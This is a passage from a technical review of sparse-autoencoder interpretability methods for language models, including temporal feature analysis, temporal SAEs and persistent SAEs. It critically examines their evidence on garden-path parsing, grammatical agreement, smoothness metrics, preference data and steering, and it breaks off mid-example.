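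Editing TFA's predictive code worked as expected for four of the nine nodes in the grid. The main text says that no other code allowed such edits, but an appendix figure caption adds that two of those four nodes also responded to edits of TFA's novel code. The two codes therefore differ on two of the nine nodes. None of the standard SAEs gave a clear success.

This experiment is the only one of the three that changes the model's behaviour, and it is stronger evidence than the maps or projections. Five nodes didn't respond, though, and the edits may have differed in size. On ordinary text, the predictive part is much longer than the novel part. If the same holds for the grid, replacing the predictive part can change an activation more than replacing the novel part. Edits of equal length, along with random edits of that length, would show whether the direction of the change matters.

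The edits also concern the model's position on the grid, which changes with every word, while the grid itself stays the same throughout the text. A successful edit therefore shows that the predictive code contains contextual information about the current token, but not that it isolates the grid.

In this version of the task, each node has only one word, so a code for the position is hard to distinguish from a code for the word. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* uses a variant that separates the two. The walk moves between hidden nodes that each have several words, and each step adds a random one of the current node's words to the text. A feature that fired on all the words of one node would have to represent something the model had learned from the text, because nothing else connects those words.

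## Garden-path sentences and grammatical structure

"The old man the boat" is a complete English sentence, but most people have to read it twice to understand it. They take "the old man" to mean one man and then find no verb. In the correct reading, "the old" means old people, and "man" is a verb meaning to crew. Linguists call this a garden-path sentence because its opening suggests one parse (a division into phrases with grammatical roles) and the rest requires another.

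A person can reread the sentence, but the language models in these experiments work only from left to right. The activation at "man" therefore contains no information about "the boat" and doesn't change when the model reaches those words. The best a model can do at "man" is allow for both parses.

Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, give the mathematical reason. The most accurate probability for the next word $w$ is an average over all parses $s$ of the context $c$, weighted by the probability of each parse:

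$$P(w \mid c) = \sum_{s} P(w \mid s, c)\, P(s \mid c)$$

Suppose that after "The old man", the noun reading of "man" has a probability of 0.98 and the verb reading 0.02. The next word is "the" with a probability of 0.001 under the noun reading and 0.4 under the verb reading. The overall probability of "the" is the weighted average, about 0.009. A model that had dropped the verb reading would give "the" a probability of only 0.001, about a ninth of that. Once "the" appears, the probability of the verb reading rises to about 0.89. The noun reading is still possible because the text could continue "The old man the boat rescued was cold".

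Models don't necessarily handle these sentences as people do. Timkey and colleagues cite an experiment with sentences like "The girl fed the lamb was upset", in which readers spent over 300 milliseconds longer on three words than in an unambiguous version. GPT-2's probabilities predict a delay of only about 8 milliseconds. When Timkey and colleagues limited a parsing model to fewer parses at a time, down to one, the predicted delay grew but stayed far below the human one. This suggests that people do more than predict, and may, for example, reanalyse the sentence.

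### Comparing phrases with TFA

Lubana and colleagues used garden-path sentences to test whether TFA captures grammar that depends on context. They clustered the words in a few examples by their codes. Standard SAE codes tended to group words according to the misleading parse, while TFA's predictive code grouped words that belong together in the correct parse.

For a larger test, GPT-5 wrote 50 garden-path sentences of 20 to 40 tokens and an unambiguous control for each. Some controls replace a word, so that "The old man the boat" becomes "The sailors man the boat". Others add punctuation, so that "The old train the young fight" becomes "The old train, the young fight". The researchers divided each sentence into a subject phrase ("The old"), a verb ("man") and an object phrase ("the boat"). They averaged the codes of the tokens in each phrase and computed the cosine similarities between the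 averages.

Lubana and colleagues reasoned that the code must hold all the valid parses until the object phrase arrives, because nothing before it can settle the parse. They predicted that the verb and subject phrase would be about as similar in ambiguous sentences as in controls. They also expected the verb to be much more similar to the object phrase than to the subject phrase. The predictive code's similarities hardly differed between the two kinds of sentence, while those of the standard SAEs and the novel code varied widely. They conclude that the predictive code captures what the model probably uses to parse the sentences.

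But stability is weak evidence that a code represents grammatical structure. In "The sailors man the boat", "man" is almost certainly a verb as soon as it appears. In "The old man the boat", it is probably a noun until the next word. We might expect a code that represented this difference to relate "man" differently to the words before it in the two sentences. A code with no information about the role of "man" could easily give the same similarity between "man" and those words in both.

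As in the grid experiment, averaging alone can produce the predicted pattern. Suppose that every token, including a marker that opens the text, has a code of the same length, perpendicular to all the others. Let the predictive code be a plain average of all the earlier codes. For "The old man the boat", this gives:

| Phrase | Earlier tokens that enter its average | Similarity to the verb |
|---|---|---|
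| Subject phrase, "The old" | The marker and "The" | 0.73 |
| Verb, "man" | The marker, "The" and "old" | 1 |
| Object phrase, "the boat" | The marker, "The", "old", "man" and "the" | 0.85 |

The verb is closer to the object phrase because their averages share more tokens. Any other five-word sentence divided this way, such as "The sailors man the boat", gives the same numbers because the calculation doesn't use grammar. TFA learns its weights, so its similarities will differ, but the running-average baseline missing from the story experiment would be just as useful here.

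The controls also make the standard codes' varying similarities hard to interpret. Replacing "old" with "sailors" changes a word in the subject phrase, so a code that strongly reflects the current word should change too. In "The old train, the young fight", "the young" is the subject of "fight", not the object of "train". A code that followed grammar should separate "train" from "the young", so a stable similarity would be evidence that the code doesn't follow grammar.

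A better test would keep the sentence the same and change only the text before it. After "Who crews the boat, the young or the old?", the word "man" in "The old man" is probably a verb. After "Who is standing by the boat?", it is probably a noun. Researchers could then use a probe to check whether each code distinguishes the two cases.

### Subject and object detectors in standard SAEs

*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2025) examines how individual features affect the model's next-word predictions in garden-path sentences. The study used standard SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and on Pythia-70M, a very small six-layer model.

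One of their examples is the fragment "After the woman moved the mail". Under the object reading, the woman moved the mail, and a comma is a likely continuation. Under the subject reading, the woman herself moved, and "the mail" begins the main clause, so "was" could follow. Hanna and Mueller measured the model's preference as

$$m = p(\text{comma}) - p(\text{was})$$

They then estimated how much $m$ would change if they set each feature to zero. The estimate multiplies the feature's strength by the average slope of $m$ with respect to that strength, taken at several values between zero and the actual one. They kept the features with the largest estimated effects and labelled them by hand from passages on which the features fired.

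In the illustration of the method, a subject-noun detector and an object-noun detector both fire at "mail", with scores of 0.52 and −0.39 respectively. A positive score marks a feature that favours "was". The signs make sense if each score is the change in $m$ from removing the feature, since removing a subject detector should make the comma relatively more likely. Another feature in Pythia-70M fires wherever a subordinate clause could end. In this fragment, that would be at "moved" if "mail" is read as a subject, and at "mail" if it is read as an object.

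To check these labels, the researchers changed the features while the model ran. At the last noun, they set the subject detectors to a strength of 2 and the object and clause-end detectors to zero. At the verb, they set the clause-end detectors to 2. Pythia-70M normally gives the comma a higher probability than "was" in these fragments. After the change, "was" had the higher probability on average. Changing the same number of random features did not have this effect.

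In fragments such as "The guitarist knew the song", "the song" can be the object of "knew" or the subject of a new clause. Pythia-70M normally gives "was" a higher probability than a full stop here. The researchers made the opposite change in these fragments, strengthening the object detectors and turning off the subject detectors, which also reversed the model's ranking.

Hanna and Mueller found the features using only 24 sentences of each type. When they repeated the interventions on nearly 8,000 sentences of each type, both reversals reappeared, so the features are unlikely to depend on a few particular words.

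The selected features still leave much of the model's behaviour unexplained. Hanna and Mueller tested this by turning off all other features except those in the earliest layers and checking how much of the preference remained. They call this measure faithfulness, and a value of 1 means the selected features reproduce the full model's preference.

| Model | Fragment type | Features selected | Faithfulness |
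|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | "After the woman moved the mail" | 65 | 3.48 |
| Pythia-70M | "The guitarist knew the song" | 155 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2B | "After the woman moved the mail" | 182 | 0.23 |
| Gemma-2-2B | "The guitarist knew the song" | 179 | 0.07 |

The value of 3.48 means the selected features greatly exaggerate the preference, probably because the selection missed features that weaken it. Getting close to 1 would take many hundreds of features in Pythia-70M and over a thousand in Gemma-2-2B, too many to label by hand. Most of the selected features in Pythia-70M detect single words, such as "the", and have no obvious connection to either parse.

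The researchers chose the features for their estimated effect on $m$, so changing them was likely to change $m$. The more informative result is that the direction of each change matched the labels. In one of the reversals on Gemma-2-2B, for fragments like the one about the guitarist, the probability of a full stop rose from 0.000005 to only 0.004, while that of "was" fell to a billionth. Nearly all the probability went to other words, so the intervention may have disrupted the model more than it changed the parse.

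Hanna and Mueller also asked whether the model represents both readings at once. In Pythia-70M, more than half of the labelled features for each reading were active on the ambiguous fragments, with average strengths between 0.27 and 0.41. Probes trained to identify the grammatical relation between the verb and the last noun also assigned a fair amount of probability to both readings. The probes are weaker evidence, because they often assigned some probability to the wrong reading even in unambiguous sentences.

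The subject and object detectors help the model choose a continuation, but they don't appear to serve as a lasting record of the sentence's structure. When Gemma-2-2B read whole garden-path sentences and answered yes-or-no questions about them, it was right 71% to 83% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Changing the detectors had little effect on the answers. The features that mattered for the answers overlapped by at most 0.2% with those that had mattered for predicting the next word.

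### Why similarity can miss a parse

These results show that standard SAEs can have features for grammatical roles even if their codes as a whole do badly in the comparison by Lubana and colleagues. As with events, whole-code similarity can hide a change in a single important feature. If the object detector is one of 20 equally strong features at "mail", replacing it with the subject detector still leaves a cosine similarity of 0.95 between the old and new codes. But if the object detector multiplies the odds of a comma against "was" by seven and the subject detector divides them by seven, the replacement reverses the model's preference.

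Cosine similarity is also a poor measure of whether two words are grammatically connected. A standard SAE could mark "moved" with a feature for verbs that take an object and "mail" with a feature for objects. This would describe the relation well, even if the two codes shared no features. High similarity between a verb and its object therefore isn't necessary for a correct parse, and a shared topic or smoothing can produce it even without a correct parse.

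Running Hanna and Mueller's interventions on TFA's two codes would allow a more direct comparison. If the predictive code contains the parse, editing it at "mail" should change the odds of a comma and "was" more than an equally large edit to the novel code does. So far, the evidence that single features affect how a model continues an ambiguous sentence is stronger for standard SAEs than for TFA.

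### Number agreement across intervening words

Subject-verb agreement is a cleaner test of long-range grammar because the correct answer is known. After "The men in the park", the verb should be "are", even though the nearest noun is singular. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) used TopK and Matryoshka SAEs to trace how Pythia-70M handles this agreement.

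They used pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The dog that the woman sees" and "The dogs that the woman sees". They looked for features whose strengths hardly overlapped between the two versions. Then they set a feature in one version to its value in the other and measured the effect on the verb. They included 367 verbs in this measure because a feature that raises "are" over "is" might have more to do with those two words than with grammatical number.

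Pythia-70M's first layer has a feature that fires on plural nouns. Lowering it on "dogs" to its usual value on "dog" made singular verbs more likely. It also changed the strength of a last-layer feature, at "sees", that helps select plural verbs. Information about the noun's number therefore reaches the end of the fragment, several words later, probably through attention. One feature seems to help select plural verbs only when other words separate the subject from its verb.

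Removing the plural feature had a stronger effect than adding it, and features for singular nouns had less influence. Solinsky and Pakhomov suggest that the model marks plurals and treats singular as the default, and they report similar results for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. If this is right, the lack of an effective "singular" feature in an SAE may accurately reflect the model rather than be a failure of the SAE.

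They also found that steering can mislead about what a feature represents. Setting one feature high on the last token strongly promoted plural verbs, so it seemed to represent plural subjects. Without steering, however, its activation varied with the grammatical number of the noun inside the relative clause ("woman" in the example), not that of the subject. Hanna and Mueller's scores avoid part of this problem because a feature that doesn't fire on a sentence scores zero, but a feature could still fire for a different reason from the one its label suggests.

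Solinsky and Pakhomov used artificial sentences. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports that a small set of components carries most of the agreement signal in the larger Pythia-1B by the end of training, and that this also holds for sentences from Wikipedia. The paper didn't measure how well SAE features describe the signal, but it suggests that the mechanism isn't just a product of artificial sentences.

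### Pairing words with their roles

Knowing that a sentence contains "actor" and "chef" isn't enough to tell who saw whom. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that models store each word (a filler) together with its position in the structure (a role). In their formula, the activation $h$ is approximately a transformed version of

$$\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i$$

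where $f_i$ is the vector for a filler, $r_i$ is the vector for its role, and $\otimes$ multiplies every number in one by every number in the other.

Let "actor" be (1, 0) and "chef" (0, 1), and let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). With a row for each entry of the filler and a column for each entry of the role, the two possible sentences are

$$\text{the actor will see the chef: } \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{the chef will see the actor: } \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

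Simply adding the two word vectors would give (1, 1) for both sentences and lose the difference.

Zhang and McCoy trained SAEs on sentences of this form, with 77 occupations and 5 verbs. They represented each sentence with one vector, which for the three language models was the activation at the full stop. They compared the features with known pairings, such as "actor as subject". The score is the chance that a feature fires more strongly on a sentence with the pairing than on one without it, so guessing gives 50%. TopK SAEs scored 94% to 98% on the language models and 73% to 93% on three models designed to represent whole sentences as vectors. SAEs trained with the correct pairings as labels scored at least 97%.

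These high scores are only weak evidence that ordinary SAEs recover grammatical roles. A feature that fires whenever a sentence contains "actor" has no information about the word's role, but it would score about 99% for "actor as subject" if the comparison sentences are a random sample. This is because only about 1 in 77 sentences where "actor" isn't the subject has it as the object. A stricter score would compare only sentences that contain "actor", where the same feature would get 50%.

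Zhang and McCoy's linear probes are better evidence that the activations themselves contain roles. A probe for the subject has to distinguish between the two occupations in each sentence, and it could do no better than chance with an unordered list of the words. The probes were highly accurate, but the subject is always the second word in these sentences, so a probe could use position instead of grammar. Sentences such as "The chef will be seen by the actor" would distinguish between these two explanations.

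### Grammar can be slow or fast

Bhalla and colleagues treat grammar as local, while Lubana and colleagues emphasise links between distant words. Each description fits some parts of grammar, and both apply to the sentence "The men who run the bakery near the old station are tired."

| Property | Where it applies | What a feature for it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Changes at almost every word | Turn on and off with the words |
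| Number of the subject | Set at "men", needed for "are" nine words later | Fire at "men" and again just before the verb |
| Being inside the relative clause | Eight words, from "who" to "station" | Stay on for all eight |
| A subject still waiting for its verb | Nine words, from "men" to "station" | Stay on for all nine |

Part of speech often changes from word to word. Whether a word is inside a particular clause changes more slowly, although a clause seldom lasts as long as a topic. Agreement is harder to classify as fast or slow, because it connects distant words without requiring any feature to stay active between them. The model can store grammatical number at a noun such as "men" and retrieve it through attention when predicting the verb. A standard SAE may then capture the number at both words, and it would be correct for the feature to be inactive between them.

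A long-range relation is not automatically a slow-changing concept. The interventions on grammatical number show that information travels from the noun to the last token, but not whether some other feature stays active along the way. To test this, researchers could label every token by whether it is inside a relative clause, or whether a subject's verb has yet to appear, and check whether any single feature tracks the label from beginning to end. Part-of-speech labels, which Bhalla and colleagues use to test for syntax, are unsuitable here because they change with nearly every word.

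## Training features to agree on neighbouring tokens

TFA gets its slow code by averaging over earlier tokens. The Temporal SAE (T-SAE) of Bhalla and colleagues keeps the ordinary encoder, which receives one activation at a time. It changes only the training loss, which is lower when some features stay the same on neighbouring tokens. As in slow feature analysis, the order of the text matters only during training. If T-SAE features persist, averaging in the encoder can't be the reason, whereas that possibility weakens much of the evidence for TFA.

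### One group for meaning and one for the rest

A T-SAE divides its dictionary into a high-level group, which has the first 20% of the features (roughly 3,200 in a dictionary of 16,000), and a low-level group, which has the rest. Bhalla and colleagues intend the high-level group to capture meaning and the low-level group to capture grammar and word choice, because they assume that meaning is stable and grammar is local.

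The reconstruction loss is a Matryoshka loss with two levels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \|x - \hat{x}_H\|^2 + \|x - \hat{x}\|^2$$

$\hat{x}_H$ uses only the high-level features, and $\hat{x}$ uses all of them. The low-level group corrects the high-level group's errors. A second term, the contrastive loss, adds the time dependence by rewarding similar high-level codes on neighbouring tokens.

These two terms conflict for the high-level group, because its code has to follow the current word to reconstruct the whole activation but should hardly change from one token to the next under the contrastive loss. Bhalla and colleagues avoid the conflict by assuming that the high-level content alone nearly reproduces the activation. The results for TFA make this doubtful, because its predictive part explained only 11% to 17% of the variance. A high-level group that ignored the current word would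 probably reconstruct badly, so we should expect the trained group to keep some information about single words.

### The contrastive loss on two pairs

Each training batch contains $N$ pairs of neighbouring tokens, which the researchers shuffle so that a batch draws on many texts. Let $z_t^{(i)}$ be the high-level code of the later token in pair $i$, let $z_{t-1}^{(i)}$ be the code of the earlier one, and let $s$ be cosine similarity. The first half of the loss is

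$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp\, s(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)})}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp\, s(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)})}$$

The fraction works like the probability of picking a later token's correct partner from all the earlier tokens in the batch. The second half does the same for picking an earlier token's partner from all the later tokens.

For example, a batch might contain one pair from a text about baking and one from a legal contract, and the high-level group might have two features.

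| What the codes do | Baking pair | Contract pair | Similarity within pairs | Similarity between pairs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the text | (1, 0), (1, 0) | (0, 1), (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Stay constant | (1, 0), (1, 0) | (1, 0), (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1.39 |
| Change at every token | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (0, 1), (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 2.63 |

In the first row, the fraction is $e/(e+1) \approx 0.73$. Its negative logarithm is 0.31, and the two halves of the loss add up to 0.63. In the second row, both candidates look the same, so the fraction is 1/2 and the loss rises to 1.39.

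A loss that only rewarded similarity within pairs would give the first two rows the same value, and constant features would be a perfect solution. The pair from the other text prevents this, as the unit-variance condition does in slow feature analysis. The reconstruction loss also helps, because a constant code can't rebuild activations that differ.

The comparison with other texts rewards features that identify a particular text, as well as features for its topic. If the two pairs came from different baking recipes, for example, the loss would still push their codes apart, even though a baking feature should fire on both.

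In large batches, separating texts reduces the loss only modestly, because feature strengths can't be negative and so the similarity between two codes never falls below zero. With 1,000 pairs, each half of the loss is 6.9 for constant codes and 5.9 for perfectly separated ones. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of loss is better suited to codes that can take negative values. They sketch an alternative that raises the average similarity within pairs and lowers the average similarity across the batch.

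### Probes for subject, question and part of speech

Bhalla and colleagues trained T-SAEs on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs for comparison. All used about 20 active features per token. For the main test, they took the last 20 tokens of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, and gave each token three labels:

- the subject of the question, such as European history, to represent meaning
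- the question that the token came from, to represent context
- the token's part of speech, which a language-processing library assigned, to represent syntax

The researchers then trained sparse and dense probes to predict each label. T-SAEs did better than both other SAEs on subject and source question, and lost little or nothing on part of speech. They report the same pattern on both models and on two other text collections, Wikipedia and FineFineWeb (a set of web pages sorted by field).

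The paper plots the accuracies but does not give the exact numbers. For Gemma-2-2B on MMLU, the accuracy axis runs from 0.65 to 0.95 for subject, so any two SAEs differ by at most 30 percentage points on that measure. The axis runs from 0.4 to 1.0 for source question and from 0.5 to 1.0 for part of speech.

The contrastive loss rewards codes that show which tokens come from the same text, and the probe for the source question tests much the same ability on new texts. The probe's good result shows that the training generalises, but people may still be unable to interpret the features.

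Subject is the more informative label because many questions share it. But a probe could learn to recognise individual questions and memorise each one's subject. Ruling this out requires testing the probe on questions that contributed no tokens to its training set, and the paper doesn't describe such a split.

The appendix also gives results for each group of features separately. The high-level group contained more information about subject and source question than the low-level group, as Bhalla and colleagues intended, but both groups contained equal amounts of information about part of speech. The conflict between the two losses would lead us to expect this one-sided separation of meaning from grammar.

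### What the ablations trade

In ablations on Pythia-160M, the researchers changed one part of the method at a time and used probes with five features. The table gives each ablation's difference from the normal T-SAE. A positive change in smoothness means that features jump more sharply.

| Change | FVE | Smoothness, high-level group | Subject | Source question | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
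| Pair with a random earlier token | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| High-level group of 50% | −0.01 | 0.00 | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| High-level group of 10% | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| "No Contrastive" | +0.01 | +0.07 | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |

In the first row, each token's partner can be any of the 24 tokens before it, not just the one immediately before, so the features have to agree over longer stretches. This raised accuracy on the source question by 0.11 and lowered it on part of speech by 0.10. Bhalla and colleagues say the choice depends on what a user wants to find.

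The trade-off looks less attractive because accuracy on subject fell by 0.02. It should have risen too if agreement over a longer distance produced better features for topics. The features seem to have become better at identifying the particular text, which the contrastive loss also rewards, but no better at identifying its subject.

The last row's name is misleading, because the loss still has a term for time. The researchers replaced the contrastive loss with the squared difference between neighbouring high-level codes, $\alpha\|z_t - z_{t-1}\|^2$, which penalises change but includes no comparison with other texts. Accuracy fell by 0.07 on subject and by 0.10 on source question, so the comparison helps.

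Its role in preventing constant features is less clear from this row. Constant high-level features would have a smoothness score of zero, but the score rose from 0.09 to about 0.16. That is less smooth than the first group of the Matryoshka SAE, which scored 0.12 with no term for time in its loss. The paper doesn't explain this odd result for a loss that penalises change. The weight $\alpha$ may have suited one loss better than the other.

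### The smoothness score

For each text, the smoothness score considers every feature that fires at least once. It finds the feature's sharpest jump between neighbouring tokens, relative to how far the activation itself moved, and averages over these $n'$ features:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n'}\sum_{i=1}^{n'} \max_t \frac{|f_i(x_t) - f_i(x_{t-1})|}{\|x_t - x_{t-1}\|}$$

The final score is the average of $\Delta$ over texts, and lower means smoother.

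Because the formula takes a maximum, it measures the size of the largest jump, not how often jumps occur. Suppose the activation moves by 60 at each token. A baking feature that rises from 0 to 6 at the start of a recipe and stays there scores 6/60, or 0.1. A feature that flickers between 0 and 6 at every token also scores 0.1. One that flickers between 0 and 2 scores 0.03 and counts as the smoothest of the three. Weak features that never last can therefore score low, while a perfect topic feature is penalised for switching on cleanly.

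Bhalla and colleagues' appendix includes other measures for SAEs whose smoothness scores match those on Gemma-2-2B. One is the ratio of fast to slow power in each feature's Fourier transform, which was 0.75 for the T-SAE's high-level group and 0.91 for its low-level group. The Matryoshka SAE's ratios were 0.77 and 0.89, so it separated fast from slow features almost as well, although it wasn't trained to. The T-SAE's advantage was much clearer on a ratio based on wavelets, which repeatedly split a signal into local averages and differences. Its high-level group scored 3.9 and its low-level group 14.0, compared with 7.9 and 9.2 for the Matryoshka SAE.

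The T-SAE did nearly as well as the other two SAEs on the standard measures. It explained 94% of the variance on Pythia-160M, where both others explained 95%, and 75% on Gemma-2-2B, where the others explained 75% and 76%. Its average description score on Pythia was 0.81, slightly below Matryoshka's 0.83 and BatchTopK's 0.85, and on Gemma it equalled both. According to the text on the appendix's test of feature absorption, the T-SAE had fewer split features than Matryoshka, but in the table it has slightly more, 2.19 against 1.96. Both figures vary so widely that the difference means little.

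### Opposite results on Pythia

Luo and colleagues trained their own T-SAEs as a baseline for *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* and used the same smoothness formula. The table compares the two sets of results.

| Model | SAE | Bhalla: all / high / low | Luo: all / high / low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | T-SAE | 0.12 / 0.09 / 0.17 | 0.13 / 0.18 / 0.11 |
| Pythia-160M | Matryoshka | 0.12 / 0.12 / 0.13 | 0.15 / – / – |
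| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 0.13 / – / – | 0.15 / – / – |
| Gemma-2-2B | T-SAE | 0.13 / 0.10 / 0.15 | 0.13 / 0.10 / 0.15 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Matryoshka | 0.14 / 0.15 / 0.12 | 0.15 / – / – |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 0.13 / – / – | 0.14 / – / – |

The two papers' T-SAE scores on Gemma agree to two decimal places. On Pythia, Bhalla and colleagues find that the high-level group is the smoother one, while Luo and colleagues find that it is the rougher one and report an uncertainty of only 0.01 for each score.

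An explanation has to apply to Pythia but not to Gemma, and most of the known training differences apply to both. For example, Luo and colleagues weighted the high-level reconstruction error at 0.2 and the full error at 0.8, whereas the formula in Bhalla and colleagues' paper weights them equally. This change should, if anything, make the high-level group smoother, because the group is penalized less for failing to follow the current word by itself.

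One difference concerns only Pythia. Luo and colleagues used a version trained on the Pile with duplicate documents removed, while Bhalla and colleagues say only that they used Pythia-160M. If these are different models, some difference in the scores is unsurprising, though it isn't obvious why removing duplicates would reverse the order.

Each overall score is an average over all the features that fire in a text, so it lies between the scores of the two groups, closer to the group with more active features. On Gemma, both papers' figures imply that high-level features make up about 40% of the active ones. On Pythia, they imply about 63% for Bhalla and colleagues but only 29% for Luo and colleagues. Even allowing for rounding, the first share is at least 50% and the second at most 43%. If the labels are right, the two teams' SAEs differ in how their active features are split between the groups,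 and a small change in how the teams measured jumps wouldn't explain that.

A labelling mistake would also fit the numbers. If Luo and colleagues swapped the labels on their two group scores, the correct scores would be 0.11 and 0.18, close to the 0.09 and 0.17 of Bhalla and colleagues. The implied share would then be about 71%, which rounding could reconcile with 63%. Neither paper confirms such a mistake, so this is only a possibility to check.

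Alternatively, the contrastive loss may have had little effect in Luo and colleagues' run on Pythia. When Bhalla and colleagues removed this loss in an ablation, their high-level group was also rough, with a score of about 0.16. The balance between the losses can vary from model to model because squared errors grow with the size of the activations while cosine similarity doesn't, so a weight of 1 could be enough for one model and too small for another. Running Luo and colleagues' evaluation on the trained T-SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues released would show whether the training or the measurement is responsible.

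The agreement on Gemma doesn't prove a clean separation either. Luo and colleagues also measured the empirical persistence $R(\tau)$ of the two groups and found no clear difference on either model. Since $R(\tau)$ measures directions and not feature strengths, the high-level codes could still be smoother.

Luo and colleagues also joined one sentence from each of four MMLU subjects and compared the high-level codes of every pair of tokens. Similarity was 0.14 higher within a subject than across subjects, while the standard SAEs showed almost no such difference. This is only one text, but it suggests that the T-SAE's training has a modest effect on Gemma. In a map of high-level codes from five subjects, European history was separate, but the other four subjects were mixed together.

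### Spliced texts and features that linger

Bhalla and colleagues illustrate the same idea with longer passages. They joined a Latin extract from Newton's *Principia*, a genetics question and an English extract from the Bhagavad Gita, and plotted the five most active features of each SAE. The T-SAE's features stayed fairly steady within each passage and changed at the joins. One, described as "Worship and spiritual practices", fired on the Gita. The Matryoshka SAE's top features, such as those for the word "the" and for sentence endings, fluctuated throughout.

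The joins in this example are easy to detect. The language changes at the first one, and one of the T-SAE's top features is "Non-English text". A second example combines an exam question about herbicide, a letter by Charles Darwin, an article on *Animal Farm* and a question about abelian groups. Its top features include "Math concepts", but also "Formal language" and "Numbers and years", which describe style or content that many texts share.

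Choosing the most active features also favours the T-SAE. In a standard SAE, the features with the most total activation over a text are often dense ones that fire on almost everything. A Matryoshka feature for religious texts might rank tenth or fiftieth and still stay active throughout the Gita. Checking this would require a feature-by-feature search, which neither this comparison nor the experiments with events included.

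Some T-SAE features kept firing after the text moved on to an unrelated passage. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the language model retains the earlier context and that the T-SAE detects it. The encoder has no memory, so a feature that keeps firing must be responding to something in the current activation, and attention could well have carried information from the earlier passage into it.

But the feature might also be responding to the new passage. A feature for formal language would fire on both Darwin's letter and an encyclopedia article without carrying over any information from the first passage. Training may make features broader because it rewards agreement between neighbouring tokens, and almost no training pairs span an abrupt change of subject. An encoder that responds to weak evidence of a topic would do well in training, but its features would stay active too long after one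 passage is joined to another.

Running the later passage by itself would distinguish between these explanations. If the feature still fires, it is broad. If it does not, the earlier passage was the cause, and the feature describes what the document has covered so far rather than what the current sentence is about. That would still be information about the model's state, and often useful. In the bakery story, for example, the setting is still a bakery when the inspector arrives. The feature would mislead only a reader who took it to mark the current topic. This test would not show whether the language model uses the information.

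### Finding patterns in preference data

Bhalla and colleagues also tried T-SAEs on a practical task. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset contains pairs of chatbot replies, labelled by which one a person preferred. Using the harmlessness part of the dataset, they averaged each feature over each reply and looked for features that were stronger in rejected replies than in chosen ones.

Several of the top features, such as those for crime and violent behaviour, were obviously connected with harm, but others, such as "transition words and phrases" and "legal and formal language", were not. The researchers suspected that these other features reflected the length of the reply, and the data supported this. In the first 1,000 pairs, rejected replies averaged 49 tokens and chosen ones 38. People had often preferred a short, irrelevant reply to a long, harmful one, so a model trained on these preferences might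 learn to avoid long replies as well as harmful ones.

This is a reasonable example of using features to form a hypothesis, though counting tokens would have revealed the same pattern. The comparison with standard SAEs is weaker. The highest-ranked features of a Matryoshka SAE from Neuronpedia, a public library of features, looked irrelevant, including one for bicycle components. But this SAE has feature numbers above 32,000, so its dictionary is about twice as large as the T-SAE's, and Bhalla and colleagues describe its features as much more specific. The T-SAE's own top 15 includes "phone numbers" and "the word the", the kind of feature the method is supposed to improve on.

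### Steering with broad features

For the steering test on Gemma-2-2B, the researchers raised one feature at a time to strengths between 10 and 15,000. Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model, graded the output from 0 to 3 for the concept and again for coherence. Averaged over 30 features, T-SAEs had a better combination of the two grades than either the researchers' own Matryoshka SAE or the one from Neuronpedia.

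In one example, the T-SAE feature for medical case reports still produced a readable patient report at the highest steering strength shown, while the corresponding Matryoshka feature produced a long string of repeated digits. Bhalla and colleagues argue that steering keeps a feature active on every token, which is normal for a lasting feature but not for one tied to single words. Even so, the chart of average success ends at 1.75, below the grade of 2 given to text that is "mostly related" to the concept.

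The compared features weren't equivalent. The grader used each SAE's own description, so a narrow description was harder to satisfy. The comparison paired a T-SAE feature for "breastfeeding and milk" with a Neuronpedia SAE feature for terms for milk and mastitis in dairy production. It also paired a T-SAE feature for words related to "Colorado or colon" with a Neuronpedia SAE feature for Ohio.

The features used for steering also differ in breadth between the T-SAE and the researchers' own Matryoshka SAE. In both SAEs, the first group contains 20% of the features, and nesting encourages these to be broad even without the contrastive loss. Of the 29 steered features the appendix lists by number for each SAE, 22 of the T-SAE's are in the first group, compared with 15 of the Matryoshka SAE's. The T-SAE's advantage could come partly from steering with broader features. Comparing only features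 from the first group of each SAE would isolate what the contrastive loss adds.

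## Learning how long each feature should last

TFA and the T-SAE both fix in advance which part of a code should change slowly. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, by Luo and colleagues, introduces the Persistent SAE, in which each feature keeps some of its past strength from one token to the next, and training sets how much each feature keeps. The training loss rewards only good reconstruction, so a feature should last longer if its past strength helps to reconstruct later activations.

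### A running state for every feature

The encoder is that of a BatchTopK SAE. It reads one activation at a time and selects about 20 features, whose strengths form a sparse vector $a_t$, the evidence at token $t$. The decoder doesn't read the evidence directly. Each feature $j$ first mixes its evidence into a running state $h_t$, and the decoder reconstructs the activation from that state:

$$h_{t,j} = \lambda_j\, h_{t-1,j} + (1-\lambda_j)\, a_{t,j}, \qquad \hat{x}_t = W_{\text{dec}}\, h_t + b_{\text{dec}}$$

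The persistence coefficient $\lambda_j$ lies between 0 and 0.999, and each feature learns its own. The state is zero at the start of a text. Suppose that a baking feature has evidence of 10 at "dough" and "oven" and none elsewhere:

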